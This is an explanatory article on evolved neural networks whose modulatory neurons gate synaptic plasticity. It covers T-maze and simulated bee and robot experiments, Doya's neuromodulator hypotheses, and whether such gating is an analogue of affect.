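# Evolved Neuromodulated Plasticity as an Analogue of Affective Modulation

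## Background: learning synapses, evolved networks and affect

Neuromodulated plasticity is a form of learning in neural networks. A synapse, the junction through which one neuron acts on another, grows stronger or weaker with experience, and a third signal from elsewhere in the network controls the size or direction of the change. In animal brains, chemicals such as dopamine carry these signals and are also involved in reward, motivation and mood. Researchers who breed artificial neural networks by simulated evolution have found that networks facing changing rewards come to use such signals too, provided that random mutation can add the neurons that send them. Because of this overlap, the evolved signals can be compared to affect, the family of states that includes emotions and moods.

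In a typical experiment, a simulated agent starts at the base of a T-shaped maze with a large food reward at the end of one arm and a small one at the end of the other. The agent walks up the corridor, turns into an arm, collects the reward and returns to the start, a hundred times in its life. Around the middle of that life, the large reward moves to the other arm, and the agent can detect the change only by finding a smaller reward than before. Soltoggio, Bullinaria and colleagues, in *Evolutionary Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity in Dynamic, Reward-based Scenarios* (2008), used this maze with rewards of 1.0 and 0.2, and moved the larger one after 50 trips on average, give or take 15.

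An agent that always turned left would collect about 60 over its hundred trips, since on average the large reward would be on the left half the time. The highest average any agent can reach is 98.8. It loses the other 1.2 because it has to find out where the large reward is. Its first guess is wrong half the time, which loses 0.4 on average, and its first trip after the large reward moves goes to the wrong arm, which loses another 0.8.

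### A network that changes with experience

A small artificial neural network steers the agent. Each neuron multiplies every input by the strength, or weight, of the connection carrying it, adds up the results, and outputs a number between −1 and 1. Some inputs come from the maze. One becomes 1 at a turning point, another at the end of an arm, and a third at home, while a fourth gives the amount of food just collected. The agent turns left when the value of the single output neuron is below −1/3, turns right when it is above 1/3, and otherwise goes straight.

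A network whose weights never change can keep track of where the food is only through activity that circulates among neurons with looping connections. *Born to Learn* (Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi, 2017), a review of evolved networks that learn, describes early foraging experiments in which fixed-weight networks with loops did about as well as networks with changeable weights. The weights are the more obvious place to store a memory.

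The simplest rule for changing them is Hebbian plasticity, after the psychologist Donald Hebb. The change in a connection's weight is the product of the activity of the two neurons it joins and a learning rate:

Δw = η · x_i · x_j

Here x_j is the activity of the sending neuron, x_i that of the receiving neuron, and η the learning rate. With η at 0.1 and both neurons at 0.5, the weight rises by 0.025; if one of the neurons is at −0.5 instead, it falls by the same amount. The product does not depend on the outcome of the trip, because the activity that sends the agent left is the same whether the left arm holds 1.0 or 0.2, and the food arrives several steps after the turn. Plain Hebbian networks can partly get around this, because the neuron that signals food also has synapses, and its activity enters the product there. However, learning that never stops can overwrite what the network learned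 before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A modulatory neuron addresses both problems by multiplying the weight change at its target neuron, so that learning can be limited to certain times and parts of the network.

### Lifetimes inside generations

Neuroevolution produces the agent's network by repeated variation and selection rather than by conventional training. Each network starts from a genome, a list of numbers that in the maze experiment holds the starting weights and five parameters of the learning rule. A program builds a network from each genome, runs it through a lifetime of a hundred trips and scores it. It then lines up the genomes, divides the line into groups of five and copies the best genome in each group over the other four. Small random changes to the copies, including the occasional added or deleted neuron, create variety in the next generation. Soltoggio and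 colleagues ran 300 genomes for 600 generations on this maze, a total of 180,000 lifetimes and 18 million trips.

Experience therefore changes an agent's weights within its lifetime, while selection changes genomes much more slowly, across generations. The changed weights are lost when the agent dies, and its descendants inherit only the starting weights and the rule for changing them.

Evolution and learning can therefore store different things. The 2017 review separates facts that stay constant from facts that change. Walking straight in a corridor is right in every generation, so selection can make the skill innate. Learning may even speed up the evolution of such a skill, in what biologists call the Baldwin effect, and then become unnecessary. The location of food changes within a lifetime, so a genome that fixed it would be wrong for about half of every life, and evolution can at most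 supply a way of learning where the food is. The review points out that people likewise learn to read and drive, though neither skill existed while their brains were evolving.

### Fitness and the reward input

Loose talk about "reward" in these experiments runs together two quantities that have to stay apart.

Fitness is the score that the experimenter's program computes for an agent's whole life and uses to choose which genomes to copy. In the maze, it is the total food collected, minus 0.3 for every trip on which the agent fails to get home and 0.4 for every crash. The agent has no access to its fitness, but it does receive a reward input while it lives. This input stays at zero as the agent walks, and at the end of an arm it takes the value of the food there.

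Fitness and the reward input usually rise and fall together, because experimenters commonly define fitness as the sum of the rewards collected in a lifetime. But fitness determines which genomes are copied, whereas the reward input affects synapses during an agent's lifetime. The penalties for crashing and getting lost also count only towards fitness, so selection weeds out agents that crash even though no agent ever receives a signal that crashing is bad.

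The reward input also has no built-in meaning. To a randomly wired network, it is just another number, like the input that marks a junction. In *Evolving Neuromodulatory Topologies for Reinforcement Learning-like Problems* (2007), Soltoggio, Dürr and colleagues evolved networks on a foraging task in which a simulated bee chose between flowers whose rewards changed. In a run that the 2017 review reproduces, fitness stagnated for roughly 1,000 generations of 100 individuals, even though the reward signal was available throughout. Fitness jumped when one network came to use that signal to change its weights.

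Selection need not favour networks that collect more food. In work covered by the same review, Sebastian Risi and colleagues evolved networks in a T-maze by favouring behaviour unlike any seen before. This method, called novelty search, did significantly better than selecting for performance, because early, imperfect forms of learning often score worse than a brittle strategy with no learning. The criterion that guides evolution across generations can therefore be entirely different from the signal that guides an individual's learning within its lifetime. Affect tracks how things are going within an animal's own life, so the place to look for its counterpart in an evolved agent is the reward input and what the network does with it.

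### Neuromodulators and Doya's proposal

The modulatory neurons in these networks take their name from biology. The Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' page *Neuromodulation* defines neuromodulators as neurotransmitters that regulate the excitability and plasticity of other neural elements. Small clusters of cells deep in the brain release them and send fibres to much of the rest of the brain.

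Four neuromodulators matter most here. Arbib and Fellous, in *Emotions* (2004), connect dopamine with movement, appetite for reward and plasticity, and serotonin with sleep, food intake, social behaviour and mood; many antidepressants act on the serotonin system. In *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks*, Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2025) write that noradrenaline supports vigilance and attention, and that acetylcholine supports attention and the forming of new memories.

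In 2002 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed a tidier division of labour. He took it from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward which actions pay. Algorithms of this kind have settings that an engineer must normally tune by hand, and Doya's idea was that neuromodulators do the tuning in the brain. Dopamine carries the learning signal itself, and each of the other three sets one parameter. For an agent that keeps a running estimate of what each arm of the maze is worth, the proposal comes to this:

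| Neuromodulator | Quantity in Doya's proposal | What the quantity does |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Reward prediction error, δ (reward received minus reward expected) | Supplies the correction: an agent that expects 1.0 and finds 0.2 gets −0.8 |
| Serotonin | Discount factor, γ | Sets how far ahead future reward counts; a value of 0.9 reaches about ten steps |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature, β | Sets how strictly the agent picks the better arm: with arms worth 1.0 and 0.2, on 69% of trips at β = 1 and 98% at β = 5 |
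| Acetylcholine | Learning rate, α | Sets how much of the correction the agent applies: after a meal of 0.2, an estimate of 1.0 drops to 0.6 at α = 0.5 and to 0.92 at α = 0.1 |

Doya offered these as hypotheses, and later evidence has made them less clear-cut. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a course text from Doya's institute, OIST, cites good support for the serotonin hypothesis: serotonin neurons in rats fire more while the animals wait for food, and several laboratories found that stimulating such neurons promotes behaviour aimed at delayed rewards. But it also cites work that gives serotonin a role in adjusting the learning rate, which Doya had assigned to acetylcholine. In the same year as Doya's proposal, *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine* (Daw, Kakade and Dayan, 2002) proposed instead that a slow serotonin signal represents the long-run average rate of reward. Brain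 scans of macaques in *Complementary roles of serotonergic and cholinergic systems in decisions* (Khalighinejad, Manohar and colleagues, 2022) fit that idea rather well: activity in a main source of serotonin tracked the average value of the animals' surroundings. Dopamine neurons respond to movement and threats as well as to prediction errors. Mei and colleagues conclude that several neuromodulators typically contribute to any one task. Doya's proposal holds up better as a list of quantities that a learning brain has to regulate than as an account of which chemical regulates each one.

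### Affect, its role and its feeling

Doya had already set out the same four hypotheses in a 1999 conference abstract, *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*. There he linked them to emotion, suggesting that emotion be treated as the brain's metalearning system, which adjusts how learning proceeds. He also attributed many affective disorders to runaway learning systems, but the abstract gives no evidence for this. The idea about emotion is more useful because it describes a function that a very simple network might also perform.

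There are no generally agreed definitions of affect and related terms, so these are working definitions. Affect covers the states that register how well or badly things are going and adjust behaviour accordingly. An emotion is an affective state about something in particular, such as fear of a dog, and it usually passes fairly soon. A mood lasts longer, is not about any single thing, and biases many judgements and choices at once. For example, someone in a low mood expects less of food, company and the weather. Valence is the positive or negative character of an affective state. Relief and joy both have positive valence, although they differ in most other respects.

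These words can name either what a state does or what it is like to be in it. Fear narrows attention, readies the body for flight and makes the animal avoid the place later; it also feels like something, at least in people. Arbib and Fellous, discussing robots, set feeling aside because "we have no criterion for saying that a robot has 'feelings'", and ask how emotion helps organise behaviour, by which they mean choosing actions, directing attention and learning. They add that not every emotion need resemble a human one. On this approach, a state in a machine can be a functional counterpart of an animal's emotion by playing the same causal role. Whether the machine feels anything stays open, whatever we find about the state's role.

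Arbib and Fellous also suggest that signals broadcast widely through a robot's controller, with specific local effects at their targets, could stand in for neuromodulation, and that some of them might produce states analogous to emotional ones. A modulatory neuron in an evolved network resembles a small version of this arrangement, though it may reach only one target. Its signal may play an affective role, meaning that it registers how things are going for the agent and adjusts what the agent does, or it may only switch learning on at convenient moments.

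It may also matter whether the signal evolved. Researchers have built such networks by hand too; Soltoggio and colleagues mention a 2002 network by Sporns and Alexander whose weights changed in response to reinforcement signals. Arbib and Fellous characterise emotion in a way that depends on neither physical substrate nor evolutionary history, so if a hand-built network and an evolved one worked in exactly the same way, their account would count both as analogues of affect or neither. On the alternative view, a signal's origin matters. Dopamine systems persist in animals because they helped the animals' ancestors, and a modulatory neuron that survived 600 generations of selection is there for a similar reason, whereas the one in the hand-built network is there because a designer wanted it.

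## How a modulatory neuron gates learning

The networks that Soltoggio and colleagues evolved for the maze contain two types of neuron. Standard neurons excite or inhibit the neurons they connect to. Modulatory neurons also have weighted connections, but their output affects only how the receiving neuron's synapses learn. A neuron added by mutation is equally likely to be either type, so selection determines how many modulatory neurons a network keeps and where their signals go.

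### Two sums in every neuron

At each step, every neuron adds up its inputs twice. Signals from the sensors and from standard neurons go into one total, the activation a. Signals from modulatory neurons go into a separate total, m. For neuron i:

a_i = Σ w_ji · x_j, over the sensors and standard neurons j

m_i = Σ w_ji · x_j, over the modulatory neurons j

Here w_ji is the weight of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and x_j is the output of neuron j. A neuron's own output depends only on a:

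x_i = tanh(a_i / 2)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. An activation of 0 gives an output of 0, an activation of 1 gives 0.46, and an activation of 4 gives 0.96.

Suppose a neuron receives 0.5 from a standard neuron through a weight of 2, and 0.5 from a modulatory neuron through a weight of −3. Its standard activation a is 1 and its modulatory activation m is −1.5. It outputs 0.46, the same as it would without the modulatory neuron.

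Modulatory neurons follow the same equations as standard neurons and receive input from sensors and standard neurons. Each also has its own m, so one modulatory neuron can regulate how another learns.

### The learning rule

The total m matters when the weights change:

Δw_ji = tanh(m_i / 2) · η · [A·x_j·x_i + B·x_j + C·x_i + D]

The expression in brackets determines which activity changes a weight, and the learning rate η scales the change. The factor tanh(m/2) is the gate. When m is 0, the gate is 0 and the weights into that neuron don't change, however active the neurons are. As m rises, the gate approaches 1 and the change approaches its full size.

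A negative m makes the gate negative. Activity that would have strengthened a connection then weakens it by the same amount, so the signal can reverse learning as well as stop it. Negative values arise easily because both a modulatory neuron's output and the weight that carries it can be negative. By contrast, the modulatory neurons in Soltoggio and colleagues' earlier bee networks had outputs only between 0 and 1.

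In his doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary and Computational Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity* (2008), Soltoggio treats the four terms in the brackets as separate forms of plasticity. The table gives an example of each. In each example, the receiving neuron has an output of 0.5 and two incoming connections, one from a neuron with an output of 0.8 and one from a silent neuron. The gate is 0.5, η is 1, and only the term being illustrated is active, with a coefficient of 1.

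| Term | What drives the change | Change at the active connection | Change at the silent connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sender and receiver active together (Hebbian) | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | Sender active | 0.40 | 0 |
| C | Receiver active | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D | Modulation alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The A and B terms can change connections into the same neuron by different amounts, because they leave a connection unchanged when its sending neuron is silent. The C and D terms change every connection into the neuron by the same amount. D applies even when both the sending and receiving neurons are silent, and in one set of runs Soltoggio found that D alone was enough for networks to learn a maze with four ends.

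The whole network uses the same five numbers, A, B, C, D and η, so any difference in learning between neighbouring neurons, or between the food and the corridor, has to come from m or from the activity of the neurons. All the synapses into a neuron share a single m. Soltoggio considered giving each synapse its own modulatory signal, but that would have considerably enlarged the space of possible networks. A modulatory neuron can connect to one neuron or to many, so the model allows both targeted and broadcast signals.

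The learning rule applies only to connections from sensors and standard neurons, so connections that carry modulation keep their initial weights.

The model simplifies the biology considerably. It was partly inspired by evidence that synaptic growth lasts longer when modulatory chemicals are present. In the model, modulation affects the size and direction of a weight change but not how long it lasts, because a weight keeps its value until the rule changes it again. Soltoggio claims no biological accuracy beyond "loose inspiring principles".

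### An evolved rule with numbers

One of the evolved networks that Soltoggio and colleagues print has the rule A = 0, B = 0, C = −0.38, D = 0 and η = −94.6. Three of the four terms vanish. Multiplying the two remaining numbers gives 35.9, so the rule becomes:

Δw = 35.9 · tanh(m/2) · x_i

Only the receiving neuron's output and its modulation matter. If the output is 0.1, each incoming weight changes as follows:

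- at m = 0, it does not change;
- at m = 1, it rises by 1.66;
- at m = −1, it falls by 1.66.

Soltoggio's program limits weights to between −10 and 10, so a change of 1.66 is about a twelfth of the full range. That change comes from a weak output of 0.1, but at an output of 0.9 and an m of 1.5, the formula gives a change of more than 20, enough to take a weight from one limit to the other in a single update. With a learning rate this large, the weights behave more like switches than gradual records of experience.

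The published descriptions differ in two details that affect these figures. The thesis gives η for the same network as −94.6 in one place and 94.6 in another. The calculations here use −94.6, as in the conference paper; the positive value would reverse the direction of every change. The thesis also writes the gate as tanh(m), which is 0.76 at m = 1, but both the thesis and the paper report a factor of 0.462 for that case, which matches tanh(m/2).

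A third detail is that, according to the thesis, neurons in the 2008 experiments had a nonzero default level of m, which the paper's equations leave out. The thesis gives 1 as an example. With that default, a neuron that receives no modulation learns all the time, at 0.462 of the full rate. A modulatory input of −1 stops its learning, and an input of −2 reverses it. In the example above, these three inputs would change the weight by 1.66, 0 and −1.66. A modulatory neuron may therefore often suppress learning. Soltoggio chose this setting so that networks could learn without modulatory neurons, and any that evolved would be there only for their modulation. The bee networks had no default, so they needed a modulatory neuron to learn at all.

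### Inside the printed network

The network with this rule steers an agent through a double maze. The agent passes two junctions to reach one of four ends, and has to make two more correct turns to get home. The network has two modulatory neurons and two standard neurons, one of which is the output. Its inputs are the four sensors from the single maze and a constant signal called the bias.

Soltoggio notes that all the connections are feed-forward, so signals pass from the inputs towards the output and never circulate. Activity therefore dies out within a few steps of the input that caused it. Yet the agent repeats a successful route trip after trip, so it must store that route in its weights.

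Soltoggio found that in networks with a direct connection from the turn sensor to the output neuron, the sign of that connection's weight determines the next turn, with negative for left and positive for right. If no other input interferes, a weight above about 0.69 pushes the output past the threshold of 1/3 for a right turn, and a weight below −0.69 produces a left turn. Raising a weight of −0.8 by 1.66 therefore changes a left turn into a right turn.

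Each route needs its own sequence of turns. To visit the second end, the agent turns left and then right, then makes the same two turns on the way home. If the direct link alone sets the direction, its weight has to change sign four times per trip, counting the change that prepares for the next one. The first end requires left, left, right, right, so the weight changes sign only twice. The network has to rewrite this weight even when the food has not moved and there is nothing new to learn.

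The evolved rule could produce both kinds of sequence. Suppose the weight is 5 and the agent turns right, with an output close to 1. An update at m = −1 lowers the weight to its limit of −10, so the next turn is left. The output is then close to −1, and another update at m = −1 raises the weight to about 6.6, so the agent turns right again. Repeated pulses of negative modulation make the turns alternate, while m = 0 keeps the same direction for the next junction and m = 1 reinforces it.

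This arithmetic shows what the rule can do, but not that the evolved network works this way. The C term shifts every weight into the output neuron equally, including any that carry signals in the corridor, where a large output would make the agent turn into a wall. The network would need some way to prevent these turns. It would also need to time its modulation differently for each of the four routes, and to change that timing when the food is small.

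We can't tell from the diagram how it does so, because it gives the weights at birth and many of them change during life. Soltoggio and colleagues say they did not examine the neural dynamics in detail, and they leave the relation between the reward input and modulatory activity for later work. This network is also not representative of the others. The modulatory networks that Soltoggio analysed varied widely in size, averaging 3.7 neurons and 17.4 connections, and some did contain loops.

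### Learning without a gate

For comparison, Soltoggio and colleagues also evolved plastic networks without a gate, in which m was 1 everywhere and at all times. These networks had the same choice of A, B, C, D and η, so they could use more than the Hebbian term, but every weight change was always 0.462 of its full size. Setting m to 0 instead gave networks with fixed weights.

A network can learn without a modulatory neuron. In a separate experiment, Soltoggio evolved a controller for the single maze whose only neuron was the output neuron, with connections from only the turn and food sensors. The food signal changes the output neuron's activity, which enters the learning rule and so alters the weight from the turn sensor. The food signal therefore cannot change that weight without also acting on the neuron that steers the agent. With a modulatory neuron, a signal can change the weights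 into the output neuron without affecting that neuron's output at that moment.

The printed rule also shows what can go wrong when learning never stops. With m held at 1, a right turn raises the weights into the output neuron, which makes another right turn more likely, and this repeats until the weights reach 10. This may be why most of the evolved networks could turn in only one direction after Soltoggio and colleagues disabled their modulation. The simulation also adds 1% noise to inputs and to signals between neurons. With the gate open, an output of just 0.01 would shift each incoming weight by 0.17 per update, while with the gate shut the weights would not change.

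### Changing activity instead of learning

Neuromodulators in animals regulate excitability as well as plasticity, but the modulatory neurons in this model affect only plasticity. Soltoggio sketches modulation of excitability as a possible extension, in which a third type of neuron would set the gain of its target, a number that multiplies the activation:

x_i = tanh(gain_i · a_i)

For example, an output neuron with an activation of 0.5 outputs 0.46 at a gain of 1, and the agent turns right. At a gain of 0.5, it outputs 0.24, and the agent goes straight. When the gain returns to 1, the same input makes the agent turn right again, because no weight has changed. GasNets, networks in which simulated gases spread between neurons, use activity modulation of this general kind.

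A pulse of gated plasticity changes how the network responds to later inputs without changing its current output, and the change remains after the pulse ends. To distinguish this from a temporary effect in an unfamiliar network, a researcher could switch the signal off and see whether behaviour returns to what it was.

### Memory in circulating activity

A fixed-weight network can remember through feedback loops, the simplest of which is a standard neuron that feeds its output back to itself. If the feedback weight is 4, a brief positive input raises the output to about 0.96, where it stays after the input ends, and a brief negative input sends it to −0.96. The neuron can therefore store which arm had the food while both the connection and the learning rule stay fixed. With a feedback weight of 1, the output would decay, for example from 0.5 to 0.24 on the next step and 0.12 on the one after.

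Resetting all the neurons to zero would erase a memory held in recurrent activity but not one stored in weights. An evolved network may use both. In *Evolving Inborn Knowledge For Fast Adaptation in Dynamic POMDP Problems*, Ben-Iwhiwhu, Chen and colleagues (2020) reused the 2008 model as the controller for agents that navigate from images, and they list recurrent connections and rapidly changing modulated weights as two forms of memory available to it. So an agent that adapts when the food moves might be relying on recurrent connections, even if its network contains modulatory neurons.

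The network recomputes the modulatory total m at every step, so m is not a form of memory, and it returns to zero, or to the default, as soon as the modulatory neurons fall silent. For future work, Soltoggio proposes a version in which m would move only part of the way towards its new value at each step. If it moved a tenth of the way, an m of 1 would still be about 0.35 ten steps after the signal stopped.

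In the existing model, modulation can last only while something keeps driving the modulatory neuron, such as a constant input or a loop of standard neurons. A loop of modulatory neurons alone could not do this, because their signals add to m and never to the activation that produces an output. Experience can also change how strongly a modulatory neuron responds to the same input for the rest of the agent's life, because its connections from sensors and standard neurons are plastic.

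## When modulatory neurons evolve and what they add to performance

To measure what modulatory neurons add to performance, Soltoggio and colleagues evolved maze agents under three conditions: fixed-weight networks, plastic networks without modulatory neurons, and modulatory networks. They ran each condition 50 times in each of two mazes, starting each run from random networks. After each run, they tested the best individual of the last generation over 100 new lifetimes with different starting conditions and averaged the reward it collected.

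### One junction or two

The single maze is the one from the opening example, where the highest possible average is 98.8. In the double maze, one of the four ends holds a reward of 1.0 and the other three hold 0.2. A life lasts 200 trips, and the large reward moves about every 50 trips, or about three times in a life. An agent that always visited the same end would collect about 80, because the large reward would be there a quarter of the time.

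The highest average an agent can reach in the double maze is 195.2. Soltoggio and colleagues don't derive this figure, but it follows exactly if each move places the large reward at one of the four ends at random, so that one time in four it stays where it was. At the start of its life, a perfect agent tries 1.5 wrong ends on average before it finds the large reward. It loses 0.8 at each wrong end, or 1.2 on average. When the reward changes ends, the agent wastes one trip on the old end and, on average, one more among the other three, losing 1.6. There are three moves, each with a three-in-four chance of changing the reward's location, so the average loss from moves is 3.6 and the total loss is 4.8.

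In both mazes, plastic networks collected far more reward than fixed-weight ones. Fixed-weight networks that remember through circulating activity were harder to evolve. Modulatory gating mattered less than plasticity itself. Modulatory networks had only a small advantage over plastic ones in the single maze, but a considerable one in the double maze, where they came close to the maximum score. Soltoggio and colleagues present these scores as box plots without listing the medians, and they warn that the exact values depend on settings such as population size and mutation rate. The modulatory networks kept their lead in preliminary runs with other settings, though not always by the same margin, and in versions of the mazes without the return trip.

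A second junction may matter so much because it adds steps on which the network has nothing to learn. Each corridor and each junction takes three steps, so a trip there and back takes about 18 steps in the single maze and 30 in the double one. The network gets information about the food only at the far end, but without a gate it learns on every step, so its wiring and learning rule have to make the unwanted changes cancel out or do no harm. In the double maze, it also has to reproduce a sequence of four turns instead of two. Soltoggio and colleagues similarly suggest that modulation helps where learning events are sparse and the agent has to memorise particular signals at particular times.

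### Taking the neurons away

The number of modulatory neurons in an evolved network is a poor measure of whether they matter. In the double maze, the evolved networks contained more modulatory neurons than standard ones, but so did the networks in the condition where modulatory neurons had no effect. Useless neurons could persist because mutation added neurons about as often as it removed them. In each generation, a genome had a 4% chance of gaining a new neuron, a 2% chance of duplicating an old one and a 6% chance of losing one.

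Soltoggio and colleagues therefore continued the runs for another 1,000 generations with insertion and duplication switched off and deletion still at 6%. A lineage exposed to that risk in every generation would undergo about 60 deletions, and it began with only a handful of neurons, so a modulatory neuron was unlikely to last unless agents that lost it scored worse and left fewer descendants. Modulatory neurons disappeared completely where modulation had no effect, but about two per network survived on average where it worked, which suggests that selection favoured them.

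This test shows that networks with modulatory neurons had come to depend on them, but not whether a network that never had them could perform as well.

In a second test, the researchers disabled modulation in evolved networks with high fitness, leaving the synapses to learn at a constant rate. The agents still walked straight in corridors and turned at junctions, which is the right behavior in every generation, and they crashed no more often than before. However, most could turn in only one direction, so they couldn't get home, and none could learn where the large reward was.

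These disabled networks also generally scored worse than networks that had evolved with constant plasticity from the start. If modulation were a refinement added to a complete plastic learner, removing it should leave an ordinary plastic learner. Soltoggio and colleagues conclude that modulatory neurons allow a completely different way of organising the network, which evolution finds more easily. They don't think the neurons add a higher ability that simple plasticity could never reach.

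The evidence supports the second half of this reading better than the first. Disabling the gate shows that the whole design relies on it, but this is weak evidence of how well ungated networks could do, and in the double maze the ungated networks did clearly worse. A score after 1,000 generations reflects both what a type of network can do and how easily the search finds good examples of it. To separate the two, someone has to produce an ungated network that performs as well as the gated ones.

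### Ungated rules on the same tasks

The results that most strongly favour gating come from a bee experiment that Soltoggio and colleagues published in 2007. The simulated bee flies down towards a field of blue and yellow flowers and lands 300 times in its life. One colour yields more nectar on average, and the better colour changes roughly every 50 flights, with some variation. The bee meets three reward schemes in turn, and in the last one both colours sometimes yield nothing, so a single landing is weak evidence of which colour is better. A bee that ignored colour would collect about 190 microlitres over its life, and one that always chose correctly would collect about 270.

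With modulatory neurons available, 45 of 50 runs produced bees that learned. Soltoggio and colleagues ran 40 controls, 20 with fixed weights and 20 with constant plasticity. Only two controls, both with fixed weights, scored above 190, and their bees learned only under the easier schemes. The successful modulated networks averaged 1.11 modulatory and 1.13 standard neurons. In the network whose activity the researchers plotted, the modulatory signal was strongest at landing and weak during flight. It dropped to zero when the bee saw the grey area outside the field, which never holds nectar.

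A year later, in *Neural Plasticity and Minimal Topologies for Reward-based Learning*, Soltoggio looked for the simplest mechanism that would work. He removed the gate and the D term from the learning rule, leaving the Hebbian term A, the sender term B and the receiver term C, which can be combined into seven rules. He did 30 evolutionary runs for each rule on each of four tasks. Two were the single maze with and without the return trip, and two were bee tasks, one with a single reward scheme and one with four. On the first three tasks, the rules performed as follows.

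| Terms in the rule | Single maze, one way | Single maze with return | Bee, one scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Failed | Failed | Good |
| B | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| C | Solved | Good, with difficulty | Failed |
| A and B | Failed | Failed | Good |
| A and C | Solved | Solved | Best |
| B and C | Solved | Solved | Failed |
| A, B and C | Solved | Solved | Best |

On the bee task with four schemes, only the full rule with A, B and C achieved top performance. Every network that solved the task consisted of a single output neuron.

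The pattern in the table plausibly depends on whether an agent's output still reflects its choice when the reward arrives. A bee keeps its output high while it flies towards a colour and lands, so the Hebbian product can link its choice to the nectar. A maze agent has already turned and is walking straight by the time it finds the food, so the Hebbian term alone fails.

So an ungated rule solved a harder version of the bee task on which all 20 runs with constant plasticity had failed the year before. The two studies differ in how the genome encodes a network, in the search algorithm, in how the output steers the bee and in some of the reward values, and any of these could explain the reversal. Whatever the cause, the 20 failures don't show that ungated plasticity can't do the task. Soltoggio concludes that modulation is not essential for these problems. He also describes the earlier single-maze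 result as showing no advantage for modulation, although the original paper reported a small one.

He did not try the double maze, and he suggests that longer sequences of actions might need modulation. His result therefore supports the "easier to evolve" reading for the single maze and the bees, but does not address the large gap in the double maze.

### A gate that reaches too far

Moving through these mazes is easy because an agent goes straight whenever its output is near zero. Dürr, Mattiussi and colleagues made control harder in *Evolvability of Neuromodulated Learning for Robots* by simulating an e-puck, a small wheeled research robot, in a T-maze with rewards of 10 and 1. The robot must avoid the walls using infrared distance sensors and learn which arm gives the larger reward. It gets two lives of 300 seconds, and the large reward switches arms once in each, at some point between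 125 and 175 seconds.

Avoiding walls needs no learning within a lifetime, so networks that do it with fixed connections are likely to appear early in evolution. Reward learning then has to be added to a network that already steers. All the synapses into a neuron share one modulatory signal, so if the steering neuron learns about rewards, its connections from the infrared inputs change too.

To measure the damage, Dürr and colleagues multiplied every weight change on the infrared connections by a factor α. At α = 1, modulation affected those connections like any others, and at α = 0 it left them alone. They ran ten evolutionary runs at each of three values, with 1,000 robots for 1,000 generations:

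- At α = 1, some networks came close to the maximum, but others never changed arms when the reward moved and went on collecting small rewards.
- At α = 0.5, the scores lay in between.
- At α = 0, all ten runs came close to the maximum.

Dürr and colleagues then examined the networks evolved in the α = 1 runs. Shielding the infrared connections after evolution made no significant difference for nine of the ten best networks. Disabling all plasticity badly hurt eight of the ten, and the other two, the worst performers, had never used it. Seven networks had therefore evolved on their own to use modulation while keeping it away from wall avoidance. Dürr and colleagues suspect that random mutations easily disturb this self-restriction, and that building in the shielding makes the search more reliable.

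The same kind of lesion, which removes modulated plasticity, made all ten networks from the α = 0 runs perform much worse, because the robots could no longer switch arms when the reward moved. This lesion stopped all learning, whereas the one in the 2008 mazes let the synapses go on learning without a gate. The result therefore shows that the robots needed to learn, but it doesn't show that they needed a gate to learn well.

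Dürr and colleagues say that their results confirm the advantage of neuromodulation over plain Hebbian plasticity, but all three of their conditions included modulatory neurons, so their comparisons can't test that claim. They do show that a gate that enables learning in the wrong connections can make evolution less successful than one that affects fewer connections.

### Why learners are hard to find

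All these experiments selected agents for the reward they collected, which can favor agents that don't learn. Suppose a mutant in the single maze learns perfectly where the food is but crashes on a third of its trips there. It collects about 66 on the other trips and loses about 13 in crash penalties, for a score of 53. An agent that always turns left and never learns scores 60. Selection for reward therefore favors the left-turner, although a small improvement in walking would put the mutant far ahead.

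This kind of fitness landscape is deceptive because the first steps uphill lead away from the best solution. The bee runs show signs of this, since the jump in fitness that came with learning happened early in some runs and late in others. Scores improved fairly quickly after the jump.

Novelty search avoids the problem by favouring unfamiliar behaviour and ignoring the score. It did significantly better than selection for performance in the T-maze of Risi and colleagues. If the program records the outcome of each trip (large reward, small reward or crash), agents that always turn left produce much the same record. The clumsy learner's record looks different because its rewards recover after the food moves. Novelty search therefore keeps the learner, which gives its descendants time to evolve to stop crashing.

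A gate might also help by limiting learning to a few moments, which would give a half-finished learning mechanism fewer chances to spoil the network's walking. The intermediate steps in its evolution would then reduce fitness less. The robot results suggest that this works only when the gate leaves the walking connections alone. If gating helps mainly by making learners easier to find, a search method that is better at finding them should narrow the gap between gated and ungated networks. We can't test this with the 2008 maze study, because it selected only on reward.

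### Two results from 2026

Two recent papers seem to make evolved modulation unnecessary, for opposite reasons. The first keeps a modulatory signal but doesn't evolve it. Lin and Chen (2026), in *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity*, evolve the wiring of a network and let the reward itself modulate every synapse. In the simplest version of their rule, the weight change is

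Δw = η · β · r · x_j · x_i

where r is the reward at that step and β a constant that scales it. They compared this rule and two more stable variants of it with an evolutionary method that leaves weights fixed during a lifetime, using 30 runs per configuration on four standard control tasks. In CartPole, the network balances a pole on a cart. The other tasks are landing a spacecraft, hopping on one leg and walking on two.

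| Task | Fixed weights during life | Best reward-modulated variant |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 312 | 324 |
| Hopper | 2,680 | 2,984 |
| Bipedal Walker | 150 | 233 |

Lin and Chen present their method as a simplification of the 2008 design, claiming that a global reward signal is enough for state-of-the-art control "without the overhead of evolving complex modulatory circuitry". However, they did not test a version with evolved modulatory neurons. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, also beat their method on Hopper and Bipedal Walker under an equal budget of 10 million steps, so "state-of-the-art" is too strong.

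The tasks are also a poor test of gating. The rules for reward stay the same throughout an agent's life, and rewards arrive all along rather than only at the end of a trip. In CartPole the reward is 1 on every step, so the learning rule amounts to constant plasticity. In their main experiments, Lin and Chen also wrote the learned weights back into the genome, so offspring inherited them. They report similar results when they discarded those weights, but inheriting them would not help an agent remember food whose location changes during each life.

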